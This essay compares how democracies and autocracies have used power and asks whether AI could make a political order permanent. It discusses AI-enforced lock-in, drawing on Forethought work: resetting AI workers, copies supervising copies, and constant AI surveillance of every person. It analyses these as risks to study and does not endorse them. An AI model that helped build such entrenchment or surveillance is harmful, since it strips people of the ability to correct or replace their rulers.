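In November 2026 voters took control of Congress away from the president's party. This is the strongest recent evidence that elections still constrain the government, since a government no longer accountable to voters would not have lost. Backsliding has also proved reversible elsewhere. Hungary, which Davidson named in 2025 as an example of a leader removing the limits on his power, voted Viktor Orbán out in April 2026 after 16 years. But in both countries human officials counted the votes, and human police and soldiers were prepared to accept the result.

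The Congress that meets in January 2027 could require automated forces to answer to several officials and to refuse unlawful orders from any of them, including the president. If Congress passed this as a standalone bill, the president could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. The rule would have a better chance as part of the annual defence bill, because vetoing that bill would also hold up much of what the armed forces want.

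## How have democracies and autocracies used power?

Preserving democracy in the leading state is worthwhile only if democracies use power better than autocracies do (g in the formula). Nobody has seen a lasting order of either kind, but social scientists have compared how ordinary democracies and autocracies treat people and found some large differences.

### Economic growth

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) found that 25 years after becoming democratic, countries were 20 to 25 per cent richer per person than they would otherwise have been, or an extra 0.7 to 0.9 percentage points of growth a year. This counts against the view, which many people have drawn from China's rise, that autocracies are better at getting rich. The study covered 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back. Countries tend to become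 democratic just after an economic slump, when some recovery is likely anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. The study therefore compared countries with similar recent growth. It also used the fact that democracy spreads through regions in waves, which helps to separate the effect of political change from whatever else was happening in a country's own economy. All the methods gave similar estimates.

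Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, objects that this assumes democracy has the same effect everywhere. When he let the effect differ between countries, the average effect fell to about 10 per cent. The result based on regional waves was no longer statistically significant once he dropped between 3 and 7 per cent of the observations. Colagrossi, Rossignoli and Maggioni (2020), in *Does democracy cause growth?*, pooled 2,047 estimates from 188 studies and found a positive effect, which varied between regions and decades and was about a third as large as that of education and skills.

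Autocracies' economies may also grow more slowly than official figures suggest. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of countries' lights at night. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so a reported rate of 7 per cent would mean actual growth of a little over 5 per cent.

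Democracy probably helps growth, but not by much, and the advantage may not carry over to an automated economy. Acemoglu and colleagues found evidence that democracies grow faster partly because they provide more schooling and health care, which would matter less for growth if machines did the work.

### Famine

The economist Amartya Sen claimed that no famine has ever happened in a functioning democracy. A famine usually threatens only a small part of the population, so a government can prevent it fairly cheaply by giving those people money or paid work. A free press warns the government early, and elections give it a reason to act. China had neither during the Great Leap Forward. Local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain based on those figures, and perhaps 30 million people starved.

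Plümper and Neumayer (2009), in *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid*, use selectorate theory to argue that any government, elected or not, may gain by doing nothing when it doesn't need the support of the people who are starving. In developing countries between 1972 and 2000, famines killed fewer people in democracies, but still killed some. According to The Journalist's Resource, the study found that moderate food aid prevented most famine deaths in democracies, while autocracies needed much more aid. Under both systems, aid saved more lives when a famine affected a larger share of the population. Research published by the World Peace Foundation on Africa's 54 countries since independence also finds that the type of government strongly affects who survives a food crisis.

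Critics of Sen's claim that functioning democracies don't have famines point to famines in Bihar in India in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, all under elected governments. The claim can't be disproved if every famine counts as proof that a democracy wasn't "functioning", as someone could argue of Malawi and Niger. It is safer to say that democracies have fewer and smaller famines.

Sen himself noticed an important limit. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze pointed out that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that India lost as many extra lives every eight years or so as China had lost in its great famine. Indian governments prevented famine but tolerated chronic malnutrition, perhaps because malnutrition seldom makes headlines the way famine does.

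### Mass killing

Democracies and autocracies differ most in how often their governments kill people on purpose. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. It attributes 60 per cent of deaths from mass violence to totalitarian regimes (autocracies that try to control nearly all of private life), 30 per cent to other autocracies and less than 3 per cent to democracies.

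These figures are rough. The count is not peer-reviewed, and the essay's writers say they aren't historians. They leave out accidental famines to avoid deciding how much blame Mao deserves for the Great Leap Forward or Britain for famines in India. Democracies were also rare for much of the period, so they would account for a small share of the deaths even if they were no less violent.

Barbara Harff dealt with that last problem in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003) by comparing only countries already in crisis. Of 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 led to genocide or political mass murder. Among these countries, autocracies were about three and a half times as likely as democracies to have such killings. This is a large difference, though much smaller than the raw death counts suggest.

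Counting killings by perpetrator can also make democracies look better than they are. In 1965 and 1966, the Indonesian army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in a purge of suspected communists. The United States encouraged the purge and provided intelligence. An Indonesian scholar raised this case in the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. One of the essay's writers replied that the United States bears substantial responsibility, but that it had to hide such operations from Congress and the public because they violated its own principles. The writer added that it later declassified the records. Other readers answered that communists make the same excuse when they say that Stalin betrayed communism.

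The reply is right that democracies have better means of discovering their crimes. But the American embassy's files on the killings in Indonesia became public only in 2017, about fifty years too late to help the victims.

### How much depends on the ruler

Averages hide how much autocracies differ from one another. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared economic growth in the five years before and after the deaths of 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents. The timing of such deaths rarely has anything to do with the economy, so if growth changes afterwards, the new leader is a likely cause. Growth often changed sharply after an autocrat died, but Jones and Olken detected no such effect after a democratic leader died.

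Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average, which means better than about five in six, adds 1.5 percentage points to yearly growth. Over 20 years that makes a country about a third richer, which is more than Acemoglu and colleagues' estimate for becoming a democracy. William Easterly and Steven Pennings warn in *Shrinking Dictators* (2017) that growth during a leader's time in office is a poor guide to what that leader contributed, because much of it is luck. This is a good reason not to credit a particular autocrat with a boom, but it is less of a problem for Jones and Olken, who don't try to estimate what each leader contributed.

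This matters for g because rulers who can do more good can also do more harm. Suppose a lasting democratic order is worth 60 points. A lasting autocratic one is worth 80 under an excellent ruler, 40 under an ordinary one and −200 under a monstrous one, where a negative score means a world worse than an empty one. If the chances of these rulers are 20, 70 and 10 per cent, the autocratic order is worth 24 on average, and g is 60 − 24 = 36. If the monstrous ruler were ordinary instead, the average would be 48 and g would be 12, so the 10 per cent chance of a monstrous ruler accounts for two-thirds of g.

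The greater worry about a Chinese lead is what a very bad ruler would do, rather than how an ordinary Chinese government would behave. People who defend a Chinese lead often describe the ordinary case, and they may be right about it. But the Cultural Revolution, the violent political campaign that Mao launched in 1966, ended only after he died, and under a lasting order such a campaign might continue even after the ruler's death.

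### What governments have done with AI

Governments already use AI to watch people, so there is some direct evidence on how democracies and autocracies use it. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of Chinese government contracts with news reports of protests and other unrest. After unrest, local police bought more facial recognition software and more cameras to use with it.

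To test whether the software reduced unrest, the economists used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on fine days. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition than it did elsewhere. Companies that won police contracts produced about 49 per cent more software over the next two years, including commercial products. In this industry, spending on repression helped fund innovation, although autocracy is often said to stifle it.

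Protest is still possible in China despite the surveillance cameras. In November 2022 people demonstrated in many cities against Zero-COVID, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. But police reportedly used phone records and facial recognition to find some of the protesters.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found 201 Chinese deals to export facial recognition and 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy it from China, especially in years of domestic unrest, and their political institutions tended to get worse at around the same time. American AI exports didn't go disproportionately to such countries. The study can't show that the Chinese technology caused the decline, since a government that is becoming more repressive would probably buy it anyway.

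Democracies buy plenty of surveillance technology. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found it in 51 per cent of advanced democracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies. Chinese companies had supplied it to 63 countries and American companies to 32. His index records which countries have the technology, not how they use it, so a city that uses cameras to manage traffic counts the same as Xinjiang, where police use them to track Uyghurs.

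Companies in democracies also sell to repressive governments. Feldstein and Brian Kot reported in 2023 that at least 74 governments had bought commercial spyware or tools for extracting data from phones, 56 of them from companies based in or connected to Israel. The Israeli government licenses these exports, so it could have refused many of them.

Democracies and autocracies differ most clearly in what happens after an abuse. Poland's government used the Israeli spyware Pegasus on opposition politicians and others. It lost the 2023 election, and a few months later the new justice minister told parliament that the authorities had used Pegasus against 578 people over six years. Elections didn't prevent the spying, but they let Poles find out about it and replace the people responsible. People whom foreign governments spied on with Israeli software had no such remedy against Israel.

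### People who cannot vote

A dominant AI power would rule or heavily influence billions of people who have no vote in its elections. Most of the evidence so far is about how governments treat their own citizens, and democracies may treat citizens well mainly because citizens vote.

American history supports that suspicion. States gave women the vote at different times, which let Grant Miller compare them in *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008). Once women could vote, politicians supported more of what women's groups had been asking for, local spending on public health rose by about 35 per cent, and child deaths fell by 8 to 15 per cent. *Valuing the Vote* (2014), by Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington, found that states sent more money to counties where more Black people lived after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended the literacy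 tests that had kept Black southerners from voting. Both changes expanded who could vote in a country that already held elections.

People without votes have often fared terribly under elected governments. The United States held almost 4 million people in slavery in 1860. About 3 million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, when a parliament in London governed India, and independent India has had no famine nearly as large. Alexander Downes found in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008) that democracies were somewhat more likely than autocracies to attack enemy civilians in long, costly wars. Voters want their own soldiers home, and bombing or starving the other side's civilians can look like a way to shorten a war.

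Still, elected governments have sometimes helped outsiders, as in Britain's campaign against the slave trade. King Leopold II of Belgium was a constitutional monarch at home, where he had to work with a parliament, but in the Congo he answered to nobody from 1885 to 1908. His agents there used murder and hostage-taking to force people to collect rubber. Historians think the population fell by millions, though there was no census. Missionaries and journalists exposed the system, and Belgium's parliament took the colony from him. The worst abuses then declined, but forced labour continued, and the Congolese still had no vote.

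Occupied Germany may be the closest thing to a fair comparison, since a democracy and an autocracy each governed part of the same defeated country. The Soviet Union dismantled factories in its zone and installed a one-party state. The United States sent food and later Marshall aid, and helped West Germans set up a democracy. American help was partly strategic, however. The United States first ordered its occupation forces not to rebuild the German economy. It replaced those orders in 1947, when it wanted West Germany as a partner against the Soviet Union, a reason for generosity that a power without rivals wouldn't have.

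If democracy's advantage is smaller for people who can't vote, g is smaller too. Suppose citizens of a dominant democracy are 60 points better off than they would be under a dominant autocracy, and everyone else is only 15 points better off. If citizens make up 4 per cent of the world's people, the average advantage is about 17 points. Judging g by comparing life in America with life in China would overestimate it more than threefold. The dominant democracy could close much of the gap between the two groups by letting other countries govern themselves, but it would give up some of its dominance.

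Democracies and autocracies both raise enormous numbers of animals in factory farms, and animals can't vote under either system. Voters sometimes act on animals' behalf. In 2018, about 63 per cent of Californian voters approved larger minimum spaces for farm animals. But in 2022, about 63 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a ban on factory farming, even though it would have been phased in over 25 years. Supporters of the moral-progress argument can reply that an autocracy would be less likely to let campaigners put such questions to a public vote.

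Digital minds, meaning computer programs that can have experiences, could be in a worse position than animals. They might do most of the economy's work, so treating them well could be expensive. Giving them votes would cause problems, because somebody could make a million copies of one program just before an election. Without votes, their treatment would depend on how much the people in charge cared about them.

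### Do populations differ too?

If so much depends on what people care about, it might matter whether Americans and Chinese people have different values, whatever their governments are like. The survey on eternal punishment, mentioned in the debate about moral progress, is one attempt to measure a value that could do enormous harm. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, the original publication, surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept 1,084 of them. It excluded people who failed attention checks, said they hadn't answered honestly, gave an impossible age or contradicted themselves, for example by saying that 80 per cent of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and 80 per cent deserved unbearable pain forever.

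The survey asked whether people should create hell if it didn't exist, and whether respondents wanted, or would themselves create, a system that made deserving people suffer unbearable pain forever. To count as a consistent supporter, a person had to do all of the following:

- agree with the statement in question
- choose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer
- say that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this

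Between 11 and 14 per cent of people in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met this standard on the statement about creating hell, compared with 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The figures in the moral-progress debate, about 16 to 19 per cent for China and 10 to 14 per cent for the United States, are ranges across several of these statements. Most of the Chinese respondents were atheists or agnostics, so religion alone can't explain the result.

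In one table, a quarter of Chinese respondents seemed to believe that at least 58 per cent of humanity deserved eternal pain, and a reader suspected that many had answered at random. The researchers explained that the table included nearly everyone they had later removed. A quarter of the Chinese respondents they kept put the figure at 10 per cent or more. The reader replied that if so many Chinese participants had been careless, those who passed the checks were probably less reliable too.

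Random clicking can't explain the gap, though. "Forever" was the last of 11 options, and three of the seven answers to each statement counted as agreement, so someone answering at random would have only about a 4 per cent chance of counting as a consistent supporter. More random answers would lower the Chinese figure. A habit of agreeing with survey statements is a more serious possibility. More than half of respondents in China and the three Muslim-majority countries agreed with the statement about creating hell when it was taken alone, and many of those who agreed gave other answers that contradicted it. About a fifth of Americans and Britons agreed with the statement.

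Recruitment is another problem, because the researchers found their American and British respondents through one website, Prolific, and the others through another, Positly. Of the Americans on Prolific, 39 per cent were atheists or agnostics. The share in an American sample from Positly was about 14 per cent, much closer to that of the country as a whole. The survey may therefore have compared unusually secular Americans with a different kind of Chinese sample. Strongly religious people tended to be more supportive of creating hell, so a more typical American sample might have narrowed the gap.

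Even a real difference in values might come from the political system. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln showed in *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007) that after reunification East Germans wanted the state to do much more for people than West Germans did, although the two populations had been alike before 1945. Four decades of communist rule had changed what East Germans wanted, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the difference would take 20 to 40 years to disappear under democracy.

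Who gets to act on these values probably matters more than the gap between the two countries. If 12 per cent of Americans and 18 per cent of Chinese people really wanted eternal punishment, they would lose a fair vote in either country. But if a random citizen held all the power, the chance that this ruler wanted eternal punishment would be about one in eight in the United States and one in six in China. People who fight their way to absolute power may well be crueller than average, which would raise both chances.

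## Can a political system be made permanent?

Even a terrible ruler has little effect on the far future if his regime soon collapses. Most autocratic regimes have fallen within a few decades, which suggests that l, the chance that the order a dominant state creates will last, is low. People who estimate a higher l think AI could remove the causes of those collapses.

### How autocracies have ended

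Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), studied the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They count a regime as new when the rules about which group can supply the leaders change. Iran has had two regimes since 1925 by this definition, rule by the shahs and then rule by the clerics who overthrew them in 1979. The average regime lasted about 14 years, twice as long as the average leader.

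Military regimes had about a 13 per cent chance of falling in any year, and monarchies about 2 per cent. With a 2 per cent yearly risk, a regime has a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a yearly risk below 0.07 per cent.

But autocracy is more durable than any one autocratic regime. Only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes therefore led to democracy. Iranians, for example, have lived under two very different regimes and could not vote their rulers out under either.

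*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* covers more than 2,000 regimes of all kinds since 1789 and finds that they most often ended through coups or through changes guided by the people already in power. In both cases insiders ended the regime. A loyal automated army could prevent a coup, but it wouldn't stop a ruler who wanted to change the system himself.

### Why the harshest regimes softened

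The economist Bryan Caplan looked at the most extreme autocracies in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In extracts on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's lost a war after 12 years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan asks whether totalitarian rule is bound to be short or whether the world was lucky.

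Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each ruler's successors are as committed as he was. They are likely to lose their faith if they see that people in freer countries live better. The regime could hide this from them by cutting itself off completely, but it would then fall dangerously far behind its rivals. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are technology that solves the problem of succession and any movement towards world government. On Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more, though he admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork.

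Old age may not have much effect on how long dictators rule. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought, 2023) cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, because most lose power in some other way first. But Stalin and Mao had defeated everyone who might have removed them, and for rulers like that, death may be the only remaining limit.

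A ruler's death also does not guarantee reform. Torigian (2023) argues in *A Hard Act to Follow* that Khrushchev and Deng won power through prestige, manipulation and coercion, and not, as the usual account holds, because their colleagues preferred their policies. If he is right, hardliners could have won instead. North Korea has remained extremely repressive through two father-to-son successions.

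Reform can also stop halfway. In Democracy Paradox's *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), the political scientist Minxin Pei says that in 1987 the Chinese Communist Party's central committee could have given the reformer Zhao Ziyang more authority to loosen the system. Pei thinks this would have had a less than 50 per cent chance of working. The committee didn't approve the change, and the Tiananmen crackdown followed in 1989.

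### How AI could remove the causes of collapse

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They assume that someone has learned to give AI systems reliable goals, and that the institution starts with more economic and military power than everyone else combined.

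The institution would first have to store its values without error. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of every digit and uses the majority answer. If each copy has one chance in a thousand of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, it will be wrong about once in a hundred million times. Keeping backups on several continents would protect the values against earthquakes and local wars.

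People can disagree about what a text means even if it is copied perfectly, as judges do about constitutions. To settle hard cases, the institution could store a whole AI system that had learned what the founders wanted, and restart it from the original file each time one came up. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

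It would also need a workforce whose loyalty never changed. Human soldiers and officials change their minds as they grow older, make friends and hear new arguments. AI systems would have to learn new things too, and Finnveden and colleagues can't rule out that learning would sometimes alter their goals. They suggest three precautions:

- The institution could often reset its AI systems to a state it had already tested.
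- Fresh copies could supervise the copies that had learned the most.
- Many copies with slightly different experiences could vote on important decisions.

These methods would be slow and expensive, but an institution with no competitors could afford them.

Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. In the most extreme version, an AI system would watch each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, so watching one person would have cost about $88,000 a year, around seven times the world's output per person. But computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade, and AGI could make the world much richer.

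Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would have to go so far. It would need to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or escaping into space. It could probably let them say what they liked, because speech would not persuade its soldiers and officials to change sides. A world government would also have no richer neighbour to make its rulers doubt their system.

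### Other ways for an early result to last

MacAskill compares history so far to a ball on a roulette wheel, which moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. People have failed to control the distant future partly because they died and could not choose their descendants' values. New technology might change both. He imagines Stalin copying his own mind, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

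Current rulers are at least interested in living longer. Al Habtoor Research Centre's *The Politics of Longevity* reports that in September 2025 a microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin telling Xi Jinping that replacing organs might one day make people immortal. Xi answered that people may live to 150 by the end of this century.

A ruler who could choose his subjects' preferences might not need to watch them. Most beings in such a future might be AI systems whose preferences somebody had chosen, and parents might be able to choose their children's preferences too. MacAskill therefore thinks people under a permanent dictator would probably support the dictator sincerely.

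A result can become permanent without anyone dominating the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes treaties that AI systems would enforce on two countries forever, even if both countries came to regret them. Two powers in a stalemate could also each make their own political system permanent. The leading power's system would then have a lasting effect only on the part of the world it already ruled, but that could still be billions of people. The formula leaves out both cases because it counts only effects that come through dominance.

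MacAskill is mainly concerned with "persistent path-dependence", in which an early event keeps affecting how good the future is, whatever else changes. Suppose a dominant democracy gives legal rights to conscious computer programs, and a century later its constitution has disappeared. The programs may still have their rights if they have become most of the population. So l should measure whether the effects of the leader's political system last, and those effects could outlive the system. This makes l higher than an estimate based on how long past regimes lasted.

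MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be. He thinks most of that reduction will come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is his own judgment, since nobody has data to calculate it from.

### What could go wrong with a permanent order

Perfect copying preserves the founders' mistakes as well as their intentions. Suppose they tell an AI system to protect the nation's citizens, and a century later it has to decide whether a digital copy of a citizen is also a citizen. A vote among a million copies of the system wouldn't help if they all shared a misunderstanding. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving the copies the evidence in different orders and avoiding any question they then disagree on. A government could avoid a question occasionally, but avoiding every new one would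 require it to stop most technological and social change.

A regime that stated its values badly wouldn't necessarily fall. It might instead leave the world with a permanent order that nobody had intended. If a democracy and an autocracy both made this mistake, the results might differ less than their founders expected. That would reduce g, the gap between the two orders, and leave l unchanged.

The people in charge also have to agree on which values to store. In China that might mean Xi alone, or it might mean the two dozen members of the Politburo, each afraid that the others would leave him out. Anyone who expected to lose would have a strong reason to sabotage the project while he still could. Finnveden and colleagues reply that AI could make a compromise easier, because the rulers could build a system that enforced their bargain so that none of them could break it. They would all have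 to trust the engineers who built it. But they could begin by securing their power for a few decades instead of settling everything at once.

MacAskill's example of Stalin has a related problem. Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of a human mind could come into conflict because each would care about its own happiness. Stalin had many of his closest colleagues killed, so a government of a thousand copies of him might be less stable than the one he led. AI systems designed to care only about the regime would be safer for it than copies of its leader.

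Settlements around other stars would be harder to control. Sending a message to the nearest star and receiving a reply would take more than eight years. If each of a thousand settlements had a one-in-a-million chance of abandoning the original values in any year, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one did so within a thousand years. How much this matters depends on whether that settlement could then conquer the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that star systems would be easier to defend than to attack. In that case, the settlements would no longer all share the same values, but life in the others would not change.

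The rulers might also decide to change the system, as insiders often have. Chiang Ching-kuo, who had inherited Taiwan's dictatorship from his father, lifted martial law himself. Machines that obeyed him perfectly would have helped him do it. An immortal ruler with a 0.1 per cent chance of choosing real reform in any year would have a 63 per cent chance of choosing it within a thousand years.

But over the same period the ruler would have just as many opportunities to make reform impossible. He could hand power to an AI system that enforced his current wishes, or alter his own mind so that he never doubted them. If each year he is as likely to do this as to reform, either is equally likely to happen first. Because reform can be undone later and a permanent order can't, Finnveden and colleagues think that a society that keeps changing will probably end up in a stable state eventually.

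### Could a democracy be made permanent?

The same technology could protect a democracy. An AI system could block any president from canceling an election, and automated soldiers could refuse to obey a president who had lost one. Some constitutions already try to make democracy permanent. Germany's, adopted in 1949, forbids any amendment that would abolish its basic democratic principles, but it relies on human judges and officials to enforce the ban.

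Americans have also tried to entrench injustice. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment meant to stop the federal government from ever abolishing slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and four years later the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. If the 1861 amendment had been ratified and a perfectly loyal AI system had enforced it, the country could not have legally adopted the Thirteenth. Consulting James Madison, had that been possible, might not have helped either, since he owned slaves all his adult life.

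A permanent constitution would therefore be safer if it protected the means of persuading people and changing laws, and fixed few of the results. It could guarantee elections, free speech and the right to leave, and let voters decide nearly everything else. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to build an institution that can change only through processes its founders accept, such as voting or moral reflection. They add that some stability may be necessary to stop someone else from making bad values permanent.

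Even this constitution would need a rule for who can vote, and that rule could be badly wrong. Most American states in 1789 limited the vote to men with property, and nearly all of those men were white. If the rule permanently limited the vote to human beings, it might leave conscious computer programs unable to vote for their own protection. If voters could change the rule, they could also use that power to exclude people they disliked.

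Free speech achieves little if nobody can be persuaded. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations who grow up without their parents' fixed views, much as Max Planck thought science advanced when older scientists died. If a democracy's citizens lived forever and designed their children to agree with them, it could hold fair elections indefinitely without its citizens' moral views ever changing. To keep moral progress possible, it might need to limit how much parents and AI companies could shape the next generation's values.

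The moral-progress argument for a democratic lead depends on whether the democracy stays open to persuasion. A democracy that does might come to treat animals and digital minds far better than any country does now, but if it permanently fixed the values of its present voters, it would probably keep factory farming.

### Would secure rulers come to agree?

Which political system becomes permanent matters less if rulers with different starting values would end up wanting similar things. Many moral disagreements depend partly on factual questions, such as whether fish feel pain, and superintelligent advisers could answer some of them. A secure and enormously rich ruler could also give everyone a good life at little cost to himself. If there are moral truths, careful thinkers in Washington and Beijing might both find them, just as mathematicians in both cities prove the same theorems.

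People who doubt this reply that facts don't settle what anyone should care about. Two rulers could agree about what a fish feels and still disagree about whether it matters. A ruler might also learn what is right and not want to do it. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes MacAskill's essay, argues against expecting people to converge on the right values and act on them. It considers this important because futures that look equally plausible today may differ enormously in value, so even modest differences in what rulers want could make the future much worse.

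There is some historical evidence for each side. Almost every government has outlawed slavery, including autocracies such as Saudi Arabia, which did so in 1962. But foreign pressure helped bring this about, and a dominant state wouldn't face any. Political systems have not converged. The share of countries that are not democracies fell sharply after the Soviet collapse and then levelled off, while non-democracies' share of the world economy has grown, largely because of China (Egorov and Sonin 2024). All of this is weak evidence about the far future, since none of these governments was completely secure or had superintelligent advice.

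Convergence also requires rulers who are willing to reconsider their values. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a regime could keep even incoherent values by forbidding the research and arguments that might expose them. Suppose everyone who allows open argument eventually reaches the same good values, and that 90 per cent of lasting democracies would allow it but only 40 per cent of lasting autocracies. The political system would still matter, because a lasting democracy would be 50 percentage points more likely to reach those values. Concluding that it makes no difference requires believing that autocrats, once they felt safe, would be as willing as democracies to allow open argument.

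If the starting values decide the result, g keeps its full size but depends heavily on who holds power when the values become fixed. If there is instead a 70 per cent chance that every secure ruler would converge, the direct effect of a democracy leading falls from 0.063g to about 0.019g.
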